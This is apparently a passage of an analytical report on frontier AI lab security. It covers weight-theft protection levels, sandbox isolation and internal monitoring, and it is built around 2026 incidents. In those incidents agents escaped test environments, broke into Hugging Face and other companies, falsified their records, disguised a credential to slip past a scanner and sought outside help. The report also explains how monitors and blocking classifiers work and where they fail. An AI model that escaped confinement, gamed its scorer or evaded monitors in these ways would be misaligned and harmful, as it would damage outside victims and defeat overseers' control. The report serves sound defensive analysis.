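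A low limit can leave plenty of room for legitimate use because text takes up so little space. A token, the fragment of a word that a model reads and writes, is roughly four bytes of text. A thousand AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second would therefore produce 0.4 megabytes a second, which fits under the limit. But a public product serving a million people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, would need 200 megabytes a second. Somebody who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic could take them in under six days. A single limit therefore protects an internal model much better than a popular product, although a lab could divide its customers among many clusters, each with its own low limit. This may partly explain why RAND's interviewees argued so heatedly about the control. Some called it incredibly useful and nearly painless, and others said it was ineffective and would severely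 harm legitimate use.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls all the software and nobody notices the theft. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the building also needs guards and searches. It also does little to protect small secrets, since a 10-megabyte file describing a training method could be sent out in 10 seconds. And a competitor can partly imitate a model by training another one on its answers (distillation), which pass through the limit as legitimate traffic.

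### Where the labs stand

The labs do not publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker says researchers' own laptops sometimes still hold weights, though she expects labs to increasingly keep them in data centres. She does not name a lab or say how capable the models involved are. But keeping weights off local devices is a level 2 control, so a lab that let its best model onto a laptop would fail that part of level 2, however advanced its other defences.

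Nearly all the company policies that METR compared promise to secure model weights, but how much security they promise usually depends on what a model can do. Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" protections, which include stronger cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* notes that Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying. Two months earlier, Anthropic had named abilities that would call for further protection, including helping a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons and fully replacing an entry-level researcher at the company, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic had also promised to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices,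 a measure that RAND first lists at level 3.

A lab can change such a promise before it has to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without the detailed warning-sign tests that this commitment included. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

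OpenAI has given the most detailed recent account of a lab's security requirements. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, had "Critical" cyber abilities. A model at that level can, without human guidance, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. Anyone who stole such a model could use it for these attacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised stronger protection and encryption for model weights, restricted access to networks and tools, isolated test environments and more monitoring. The company also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

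Eleven days later, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra or other cyber models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the changes. Engineers removed potentially vulnerable shared services, cut back permanent access rights, and arranged networks so that breaking into one part would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. They were also starting to use OpenAI's own models to attack these defences continuously. Some Astra work met the new standard by then, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

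This is good evidence that OpenAI changed its internal practice, because a company has little reason to invent delays to its flagship. It is weaker evidence of better protection against theft, because OpenAI designed most of these measures at least partly to contain its models after the Hugging Face attack, and it gave no details about how it had strengthened protection for the weights. Arranging networks so that one break-in is not enough resembles the independent layers that RAND first requires at level 3, but that does not put OpenAI at that level.

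Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 gave the risk of theft of model weights and intellectual property as the reason for delaying its next model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic evidently thought its existing protection was not good enough for that model. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule, but grants that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than a blog post, although it does not specify a security level.

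It is safer to say that the labs have not reached level 5. RAND judged that level impossible in 2024, and the group writing a standard for it is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The lower levels are also getting harder to maintain. RAND assumed that only states had large supplies of unknown software flaws, but a gang with a model like Astra could find many of its own. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Defenders can use the same models, as Anthropic has, so better AI does not necessarily favour attackers. Still, a lab that met level 3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since probably no longer meets it.

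### What takes weeks and what takes years

A lab can adopt some controls within days or weeks because they don't require building anything, though staff may complain. It can delete stray copies of the weights, shorten the list of people with access, require a second person's approval, and make hardware login keys mandatory.

Moving research into secure environments takes longer, probably many months for a whole lab. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after its first announcement about Astra. But OpenAI had been tightening its research environments since the July attack, and it was still holding back some smaller training runs on 1 September. Anthropic had still not finished moving research into its restricted clusters at the end of November.

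Level 5 takes years because it depends on buildings, chips and suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose members include security engineers from frontier labs. The task force wants labs to be able to resist an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft, published in March 2026, concentrates on whatever a lab must begin early:

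- **Buildings.** Anyone working with the protected network does so in rooms without windows, where shielding stops radio signals from escaping. Everyone enters through double doors that admit one person at a time, and nobody is ever inside alone. Adding such shielding to a finished data centre is much harder than designing it in.
- **Chips.** The security features have to be in the design before the manufacturer starts production. They take years to develop, and a lab that asks only once the chip is on sale is too late.
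- **Suppliers.** The lab has to check its suppliers and their subcontractors for tampering, counterfeits and foreign influence. Where possible it should have more than one source for critical parts. For connections between sites, it needs two encryption devices in a row, from different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The task force wants labs to prepare the slow parts of level 5 now, so that they can switch to it within six months of deciding to, but it does not expect them to work under these conditions yet. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because a lab pays for construction early but accepts the daily inconvenience only if the danger arrives. But the schedule is tight. In the draft, level 5 is mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and the draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold,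 the most valuable models could exist a year before a lab can protect them properly.

Time and money may also not be enough to reach all of level 5. RAND left out any measure that required novel research or might prove impossible, so its version of level 5 is a very large engineering project. Thiergart and colleagues, however, require labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, and concede that reliable screening against sophisticated attackers would take research breakthroughs. They also don't know whether a long-distance connection between two sites can be secured against a state, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Their draft doesn't yet include measures specifically against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out.

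Vetting is one of several tasks that may need a government. A company can ask its employees for a detailed history and interview their references, but it can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy agency. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can provide what level 5, the top of the scale, needs, including counterintelligence support and isolated facilities at secure sites. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national sprint to reach level 5. A lab committed to reaching it could still have to wait for a chip designer, a builder or a government agency.

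### Does strict security slow research too much?

The main objection to strict security is that it slows the people who build the models. Researchers work quickly because they can change code, see what the model does and try again. In the most protected areas of the draft standard, nobody may write code interactively, and all software needs testing and a digital signature before it runs. The limit on outgoing data could also prevent labs from training one model across several data centres, because this normally requires the centres to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives.

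The labs' own experience supports the objection. OpenAI reported that its new requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Among the controls for levels 4 and 5, RAND's interviewees disagreed most about those that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A few thought the level 3 controls would be enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, much of the extra inconvenience of levels 4 and 5 would be pointless.

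Better design can make security less burdensome. Most researchers need to use a model but not to read its weights, so a lab can give them a narrow interface that answers queries and runs approved operations. RAND thinks such interfaces would ease much of the dispute over how many people should have access. The draft standard applies its strictest rules only to the systems that touch the weights directly. Elsewhere on the protected network, people and AI agents can still run untested experiments inside confined environments.

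Strict security may also be worth the slower research even to someone who cares only about staying ahead. Suppose that it slows a lab by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would give a rival a six-month lead. The security is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points, or 10 points if the theft would give a 12-month lead. Reductions that large are plausible for a lab that a foreign state is actively trying to steal from, but much less plausible for one that already has good defences and is considering the last few controls.

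The objection is therefore weak for levels 1 to 3, since many of the controls cost little and ordinary criminals can exploit their absence. It is stronger for levels 4 and 5, especially if a lab applies those controls to all its research instead of only its most dangerous models. Even there, the calculation includes only the lab's own losses, not the harm a thief might do to others with the model. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that companies will buy too little protection because each further layer costs them much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

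## Isolating tests and training runs from real systems

A sandbox keeps a model away from everything outside its task, whereas the controls on RAND's scale keep intruders away from the model. Labs need sandboxes because they now train and test models as agents, which act through tools instead of only writing answers. An agent may run commands on a computer for hours. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and broke into other companies' systems. Checking whether an ordinary, well-known control would have stopped each incident is a fairly direct test of the claim about the backlog.

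### The ordinary rules of isolation

Many sandboxes are containers. A container gives a program its own files, network connection and share of the processor, so the program seems to have a machine to itself. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. According to The Stack, a successful attack on the kernel could expose the whole machine. A micro-VM, a stripped-down virtual machine, gives each sandbox its own kernel and uses the hardware to help separate the sandbox from the host.

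The rules for running untrusted software in a sandbox are much older than today's AI models. One is that a sandboxed program should have no internet access unless its task needs it. Labs usually can't just disconnect an agent that writes software, because it has to install packages that other people have published. A lab can keep copies of those packages on an internal server, so that only the server connects to the internet. The server then becomes a possible escape route, so it needs as much protection as the sandbox.

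The sandbox should also contain no live credentials, meaning passwords or keys that work on real systems. If an agent needs a key, the key should be unique to that run and give access to as little as possible.

Several independent barriers should separate the program from the outside world, so that no single flaw opens them all. If two firewalls trust the same server, an agent that takes over that server can get past both.

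Finally, somebody should check the configuration before each run, for example by trying to reach a public website from inside the sandbox. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that one assessment at the start is not enough. He says a long task can create new risks as it goes on, so each new tool or ability should prompt a fresh decision about whether to continue.

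### Why tests run with the safeguards off

When a lab sells access to a model, it adds safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The lab must turn some of these safeguards off when it tests the model for dangerous capabilities. If a classifier blocks every hacking attempt, an expert hacking model will score zero, the same as a model that cannot hack at all. The lab would then not know what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a user could do after bypassing the classifier.

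Switching off the safeguards leaves only the sandbox to stop harmful actions. If the safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful actions, and the sandbox stops 99 of every 100 that remain, one in 10,000 gets out. Without the safeguards, one in 100 gets out, and the sandbox would have to let through only one in 10,000 to make up the difference. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing with safeguards off is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

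A lab may also run a model without safeguards because it has not yet added them. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that models inside the labs have not necessarily had much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He calls this potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but does not name one. The general delay Chan describes can't be justified by the need to switch off a classifier for a test.

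### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the agents' containers had no direct connection to the internet, but they got software packages from an internal server that could fetch files from outside. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for this server.

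The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet, which it could not get. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent attacked the package server to try to get online, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents were also reaching the internet through the server.

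OpenAI had three chances to act on warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and told the manufacturer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

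Cyber tests resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt server. Just after midnight, agents were back on the internet, and they later exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in the server. From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face with the help of credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets), downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems.

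Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, because agents had meanwhile attacked its internal systems and set off an alert. These agents ran on a different internal model. They used a stolen key that was still valid and a recently published flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on the machine. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

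METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board during the main period, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

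METR and Redwood did not examine which safeguards failed, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, so the account of the failed controls comes mainly from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and published several embarrassing facts about itself, which makes the account more believable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, but METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

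Monitoring failed in two ways. The tools that were running raised alerts, but people underestimated how serious they were. Automated monitoring of models' written reasoning had mostly covered OpenAI's internal coding agents, not its research tests. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this attack.

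OpenAI had also already built product safeguards that might have prevented the attack. In preliminary experiments, adding the standard instructions and software of its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 percent of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run OpenAI tried. Unlike a classifier that blocks all hacking, an instruction to attack only the assigned target should hardly lower the score of a model that can do the task honestly, so OpenAI could probably have left some of this protection on.

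### Anthropic's unsealed tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic had run all six in or through an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that builds such tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

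The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one, broke in, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

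Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every path to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It adds that the models would probably not have gone online if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. None of these measures needs new research. The earliest incident dates from April, so it went unnoticed for roughly three months. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

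The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about newer models as a result, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

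### A second escape at OpenAI

In its August report, OpenAI promised much stricter isolation, with separate barriers around each sandbox and around the whole cluster. High-risk work was to have no direct or indirect connection to the internet. But on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within five days. Gioino counts the pause that followed as the company's second in three months.

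This incident did far less damage than the July attack, and OpenAI evidently responded faster. But it happened after the company had spent two months on repairs that it had strong reason to get right. Either the new barriers did not yet cover that training run, in which case the backlog remained, or they covered it and failed, in which case OpenAI found that working through part of the backlog was not enough.

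### Which controls failed

In these incidents, the lab had no such control, had set it up wrongly, or had one that agents defeated.

| Incident | Known controls and what happened to them | How long it went unnoticed | What the controls do not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs, May and June | Internet isolation: defeated through a shared server. Separate credentials for each workload: absent | About two weeks from the first note until staff saw some of it, then 40 days until OpenAI shut the server down | Why agents with impossible tasks attacked the server instead of reporting failure |
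| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Internet isolation: defeated again. Independent barriers: too few. Clear rule for stopping a test: absent | Nine days from the start of the attack until OpenAI recognised its part in it | Why about 700 agents joined an attack outside their task |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Replacement of stolen keys: incomplete. Software update: missing on one machine | An alert came the same day, but staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests | Why agents went on to seize systems they had no permission to use |
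| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Internet isolation: misconfigured. Check before the run and live monitoring: absent | Roughly three months for the earliest | Why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Network filter: defeated | Five days at most | Why an agent sought outside help despite the restrictions |

In every incident except the last, the lab's own report shows that at least one known control was absent, incomplete or misconfigured. The defeated controls are harder to classify. OpenAI could not have repaired a flaw that nobody had discovered, but it could have assumed that the package server had such flaws and placed another barrier behind it. On 20 July it cut the research environment off from the server and made every workload in that environment run in a micro-VM. It later removed the server. The speed of these changes,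 like that of its new alarms, suggests that they did not depend on a new discovery.

### The dispute over "misconfiguration"

Many security specialists regard the incidents as engineering failures. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the Hugging Face attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls it a major security failure that OpenAI has turned into a publicity opportunity. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* describes the attack as loud and entirely stoppable, and reports that researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline thought the agents had used old techniques that any capable human team would know. On this view, the agents did what they were trained and asked to do in a hacking test, and the labs failed to isolate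 the test properly.

Anthropic similarly describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The description obviously serves its interests, because a misconfigured network alarms customers much less than a misaligned model. But it fits the facts fairly well, since Anthropic had told the models that nothing they could reach was real and had asked them to break in. It fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model continued after recognizing that what it had been told was false.

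OpenAI's agents had to defeat barriers to get out, and METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so "misconfiguration" does not describe the incident. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, but says it occurred "in an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

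According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours they could work out the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on that check. Fortune (2026) reported that the experts who built ExploitGym had suspected some of its tasks might be impossible. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22 percent of the total, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

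That makes general hostility to people an unlikely explanation. Agents tried to falsify their own records, and succeeded in small trials in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University's engineering school, offers a simpler explanation in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*: a model pursues its assigned goal by any available means unless its developers have trained it not to. This is still misalignment, and the attack on Hugging Face was real despite its mundane aim.

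Training had also strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Some attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which made similar attempts more likely. A better sandbox would have made more of these attempts fail, so training would have rewarded probing less often. Poor isolation in May was therefore probably one cause of the misaligned behaviour in July, as well as the reason that behaviour could do harm.

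The attack needed both failures, so there is little use in arguing over which was the real cause. If the sandbox had contained the agents, they would only have wasted computing time, and the leak would have remained an embarrassing finding for a security team if the agents had respected the limits of their task. The sandbox failure matters more for the claim about the backlog, because a lab could have prevented it with what it already knew. OpenAI could have given each workload its own credential in May, but nobody had a training method that reliably stops a persistent agent from cheating on an impossible task. OpenAI describes such cheating as a long-standing problem, present in all current frontier models.

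The misalignment view changes what counts as a sufficient repair. If the labs had merely been careless with their networks, closing the open paths would be enough. But if models look for a way out whenever they get stuck on a task, every sandbox will face constant attack from inside, and each new model will be better at escaping. Better firewalls also will not explain why models behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones for the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives.

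### How much of this is hindsight

The early signs are clearer now than they were at the time. Alerts about scanning are to be expected while a lab is testing agents on hacking, so the staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have thought it was normal activity. A written request for a missing file is odd, but it hardly suggests an attack on another company six weeks or more later. OpenAI says this was the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack. The clues also reached the company in different months and through different teams.

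The decision of 7 July is much harder to excuse as a mistake visible only in hindsight. By then responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared server and created an account there for themselves. A security team that found a human intruder with that access would investigate what else he had reached before resuming operations. OpenAI resumed the tests within two days, with the package server still connecting the sandboxes to the outside. Anthropic's failure to check whether its supposedly sealed test environments could reach the internet is also hard to excuse, because that is the most basic fact about such an environment and checking it requires no foresight about AI.

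The incidents therefore strongly support the weak form of the claim, at least for isolation. In the spring of 2026, an engineer's month on credentials, network paths and checks before each run would very probably have prevented more harm than a month on almost any research project. The incidents give little support to the strong form. The September escape suggests that a well-funded lab's quick repairs can still leave gaps, and even a perfect sandbox doesn't help once a lab deploys a model to do useful work on real systems.

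The known cases are also not a representative sample. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's agents were eventually easy to find because they crashed a server and set off alarms. Anthropic's models caused no such disturbance, and the company discovered what they had done only because a competitor's accident prompted it to look.

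## Monitoring models that labs use internally

Labs run some of their models outside sandboxes. Employees use agents to write code, run experiments and repair servers, and agents can do little of this without access to real systems. Some safety tests also require internet access. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. When a lab cannot isolate an agent, it has to monitor what the agent does and intervene when something goes wrong.

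### From a record to a stopped action

Monitoring begins with a record of the instructions an agent received, the reasoning it wrote before acting, the commands it ran and their results. The agent must not be able to change this record, and agents in the July attack tried to falsify theirs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on 28 September, covers this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends write-once storage, in which nobody can alter a saved file. This also prevents employees from editing the record by accident.

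People cannot read everything in the record. A thousand agents that each write 100 tokens a second produce 100,000 tokens a second. A person reads about five tokens a second, so a lab would need about 20,000 people reading at all times. Software therefore does the first screening. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with checks that use little compute and runs more compute-intensive ones as suspicion grows.

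The checks that need the least computation are activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. Flagged activity goes to an AI reviewer, along with a random 5 percent of the unflagged activity, which helps OpenAI find out what the probes miss. The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds signs of deception or unauthorised action, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened, checks what the task was for, and can run its own code to examine the evidence. The most sensitive work, including frontier training runs and all internal use of OpenAI's coding product Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

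Serious cases then go to people. Under the rules OpenAI published on 18 August, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September guidelines recommend that software pause the run instead. An automatic pause is safer because it doesn't depend on a tired engineer deciding to halt an expensive run.

Human reviewers can also mistake a correct warning for a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that this sometimes happened when automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, such as ones that a model could complete only by cheating. As a result, some of these tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning.

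The last step is to stop the action or reverse it. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and was piling up caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy of the model. Actions outside the lab are much harder to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was supposed to post its results from a programming contest only on the company's Slack. The contest rules called for a public posting on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published the results there. The leak was harmless, and OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own record entries.

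### Reviewing afterwards and blocking in time

Labs can review an agent's actions before they take effect, which is called blocking review, or afterwards. In the second kind, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring, software reads the record of what the agent did. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a blocking classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It stops the agent's command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

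Offline review is still useful because it can cover a whole day's work without delaying it. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, and could then fix them. None had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. But offline review can't prevent the harm it finds, and Anthropic had relied on it heavily. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but for the rest, software generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

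Blocking is harder to do well because the monitor must decide using only what has happened so far. A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a plan spread over several actions. In one case described in OpenAI's post of 20 July, a security scanner stopped a model from using a login credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and openly explained why. Because of incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the session while the user decides whether to continue.

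OpenAI tested the new monitor by re-running a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have tried to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and did no damage only because it timed out. The test covered only failures that the designers had already seen. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi credits OpenAI with withdrawing a popular internal tool, but warns that a company that keeps patching the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb".

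OpenAI published this account on the day it recognised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access to the model. That may well have been true, because the attack came from research tests that the new monitor did not cover.

Fast alerts are a middle option between offline review and blocking. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI's statement that its monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began looking into it three minutes later. The July attack went unrecognized for nine days. The September response is the best available evidence that the new monitoring works on a real incident, although the only source is OpenAI's own account. An agent can still send out a file or publish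 a software package in 15 minutes, so an alert at that speed limits damage but doesn't prevent it.

### Why internal work has had fewer safeguards

Labs built many of their product safeguards to stop outsiders from misusing a model. The classifiers on Anthropic's public models, for example, block work such as writing malicious software. Labs had less reason to apply the same safeguards to their own employees. But with an agent, the danger can come from the model itself, and an internal agent may have access to the lab's code, its computing clusters and the training of its next model. Labs also usually use their newest models internally first, before anyone has had much time to learn how they behave.

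The labs' written rules have followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI said that models at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development whether or not it released them. It also said it had no such models. Nine months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had a model at that level. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to evaluate the risks of internal use before employees start using a model widely.

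Alan Chan of GovAI and his colleague Sam Manning raised the matter with reporters in Washington on 29 September. Gioino reports that Chan told them the labs could not be completely trusted to tell the public about the safety of their models. Besides saying that internal safeguards had not been deployed, Chan said that labs were not doing enough red-teaming and that the tests they publish may not reflect how they use a model. Manning pointed to the July agents' attempts to hide what they had done. Chan added that the AI tools investigators had used to read those agents' records were "super, super unreliable". This is worrying because the labs' automated screening also depends on AI models that read records.

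The briefing offers informed opinion but little documentation. The day before, Chan and Manning had published a paper with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so they are close to people with inside knowledge. But the paper is about a future risk, the automation of AI research, and at the briefing Chan criticized safeguards without citing a specific case or saying how many internal models ran without them. Gioino gives two examples, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins, but in both the lab had deliberately turned safeguards off for a test, so they don't show that an ordinary employee's coding agent runs unmonitored.

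The labs' own admissions are better evidence of a gap, because each company was describing its own systems and had little to gain from the admission. OpenAI wrote in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not extended it to all training and other work in which models used tools. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

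### What the labs say they cover now

Both companies say they have since closed much of the gap. In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. By late October it also monitored all internal Codex traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, says the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

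Anthropic's claims are more modest. It says it has put blocking classifiers on its internal cybersecurity tests and on its higher-risk training environments, some of which were still on hold at the end of August. It has also extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. For its most autonomous internal agents, it also uses sandboxes or classifiers that can intervene, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. The company was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Outside testers who receive models with reduced safeguards now have to monitor those models continuously and end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

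Besides monitoring, OpenAI's September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the run is safe enough. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not by themselves protect against an agent that employees use every day. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks a lab that carried them all out would be "miles ahead" of present practice.

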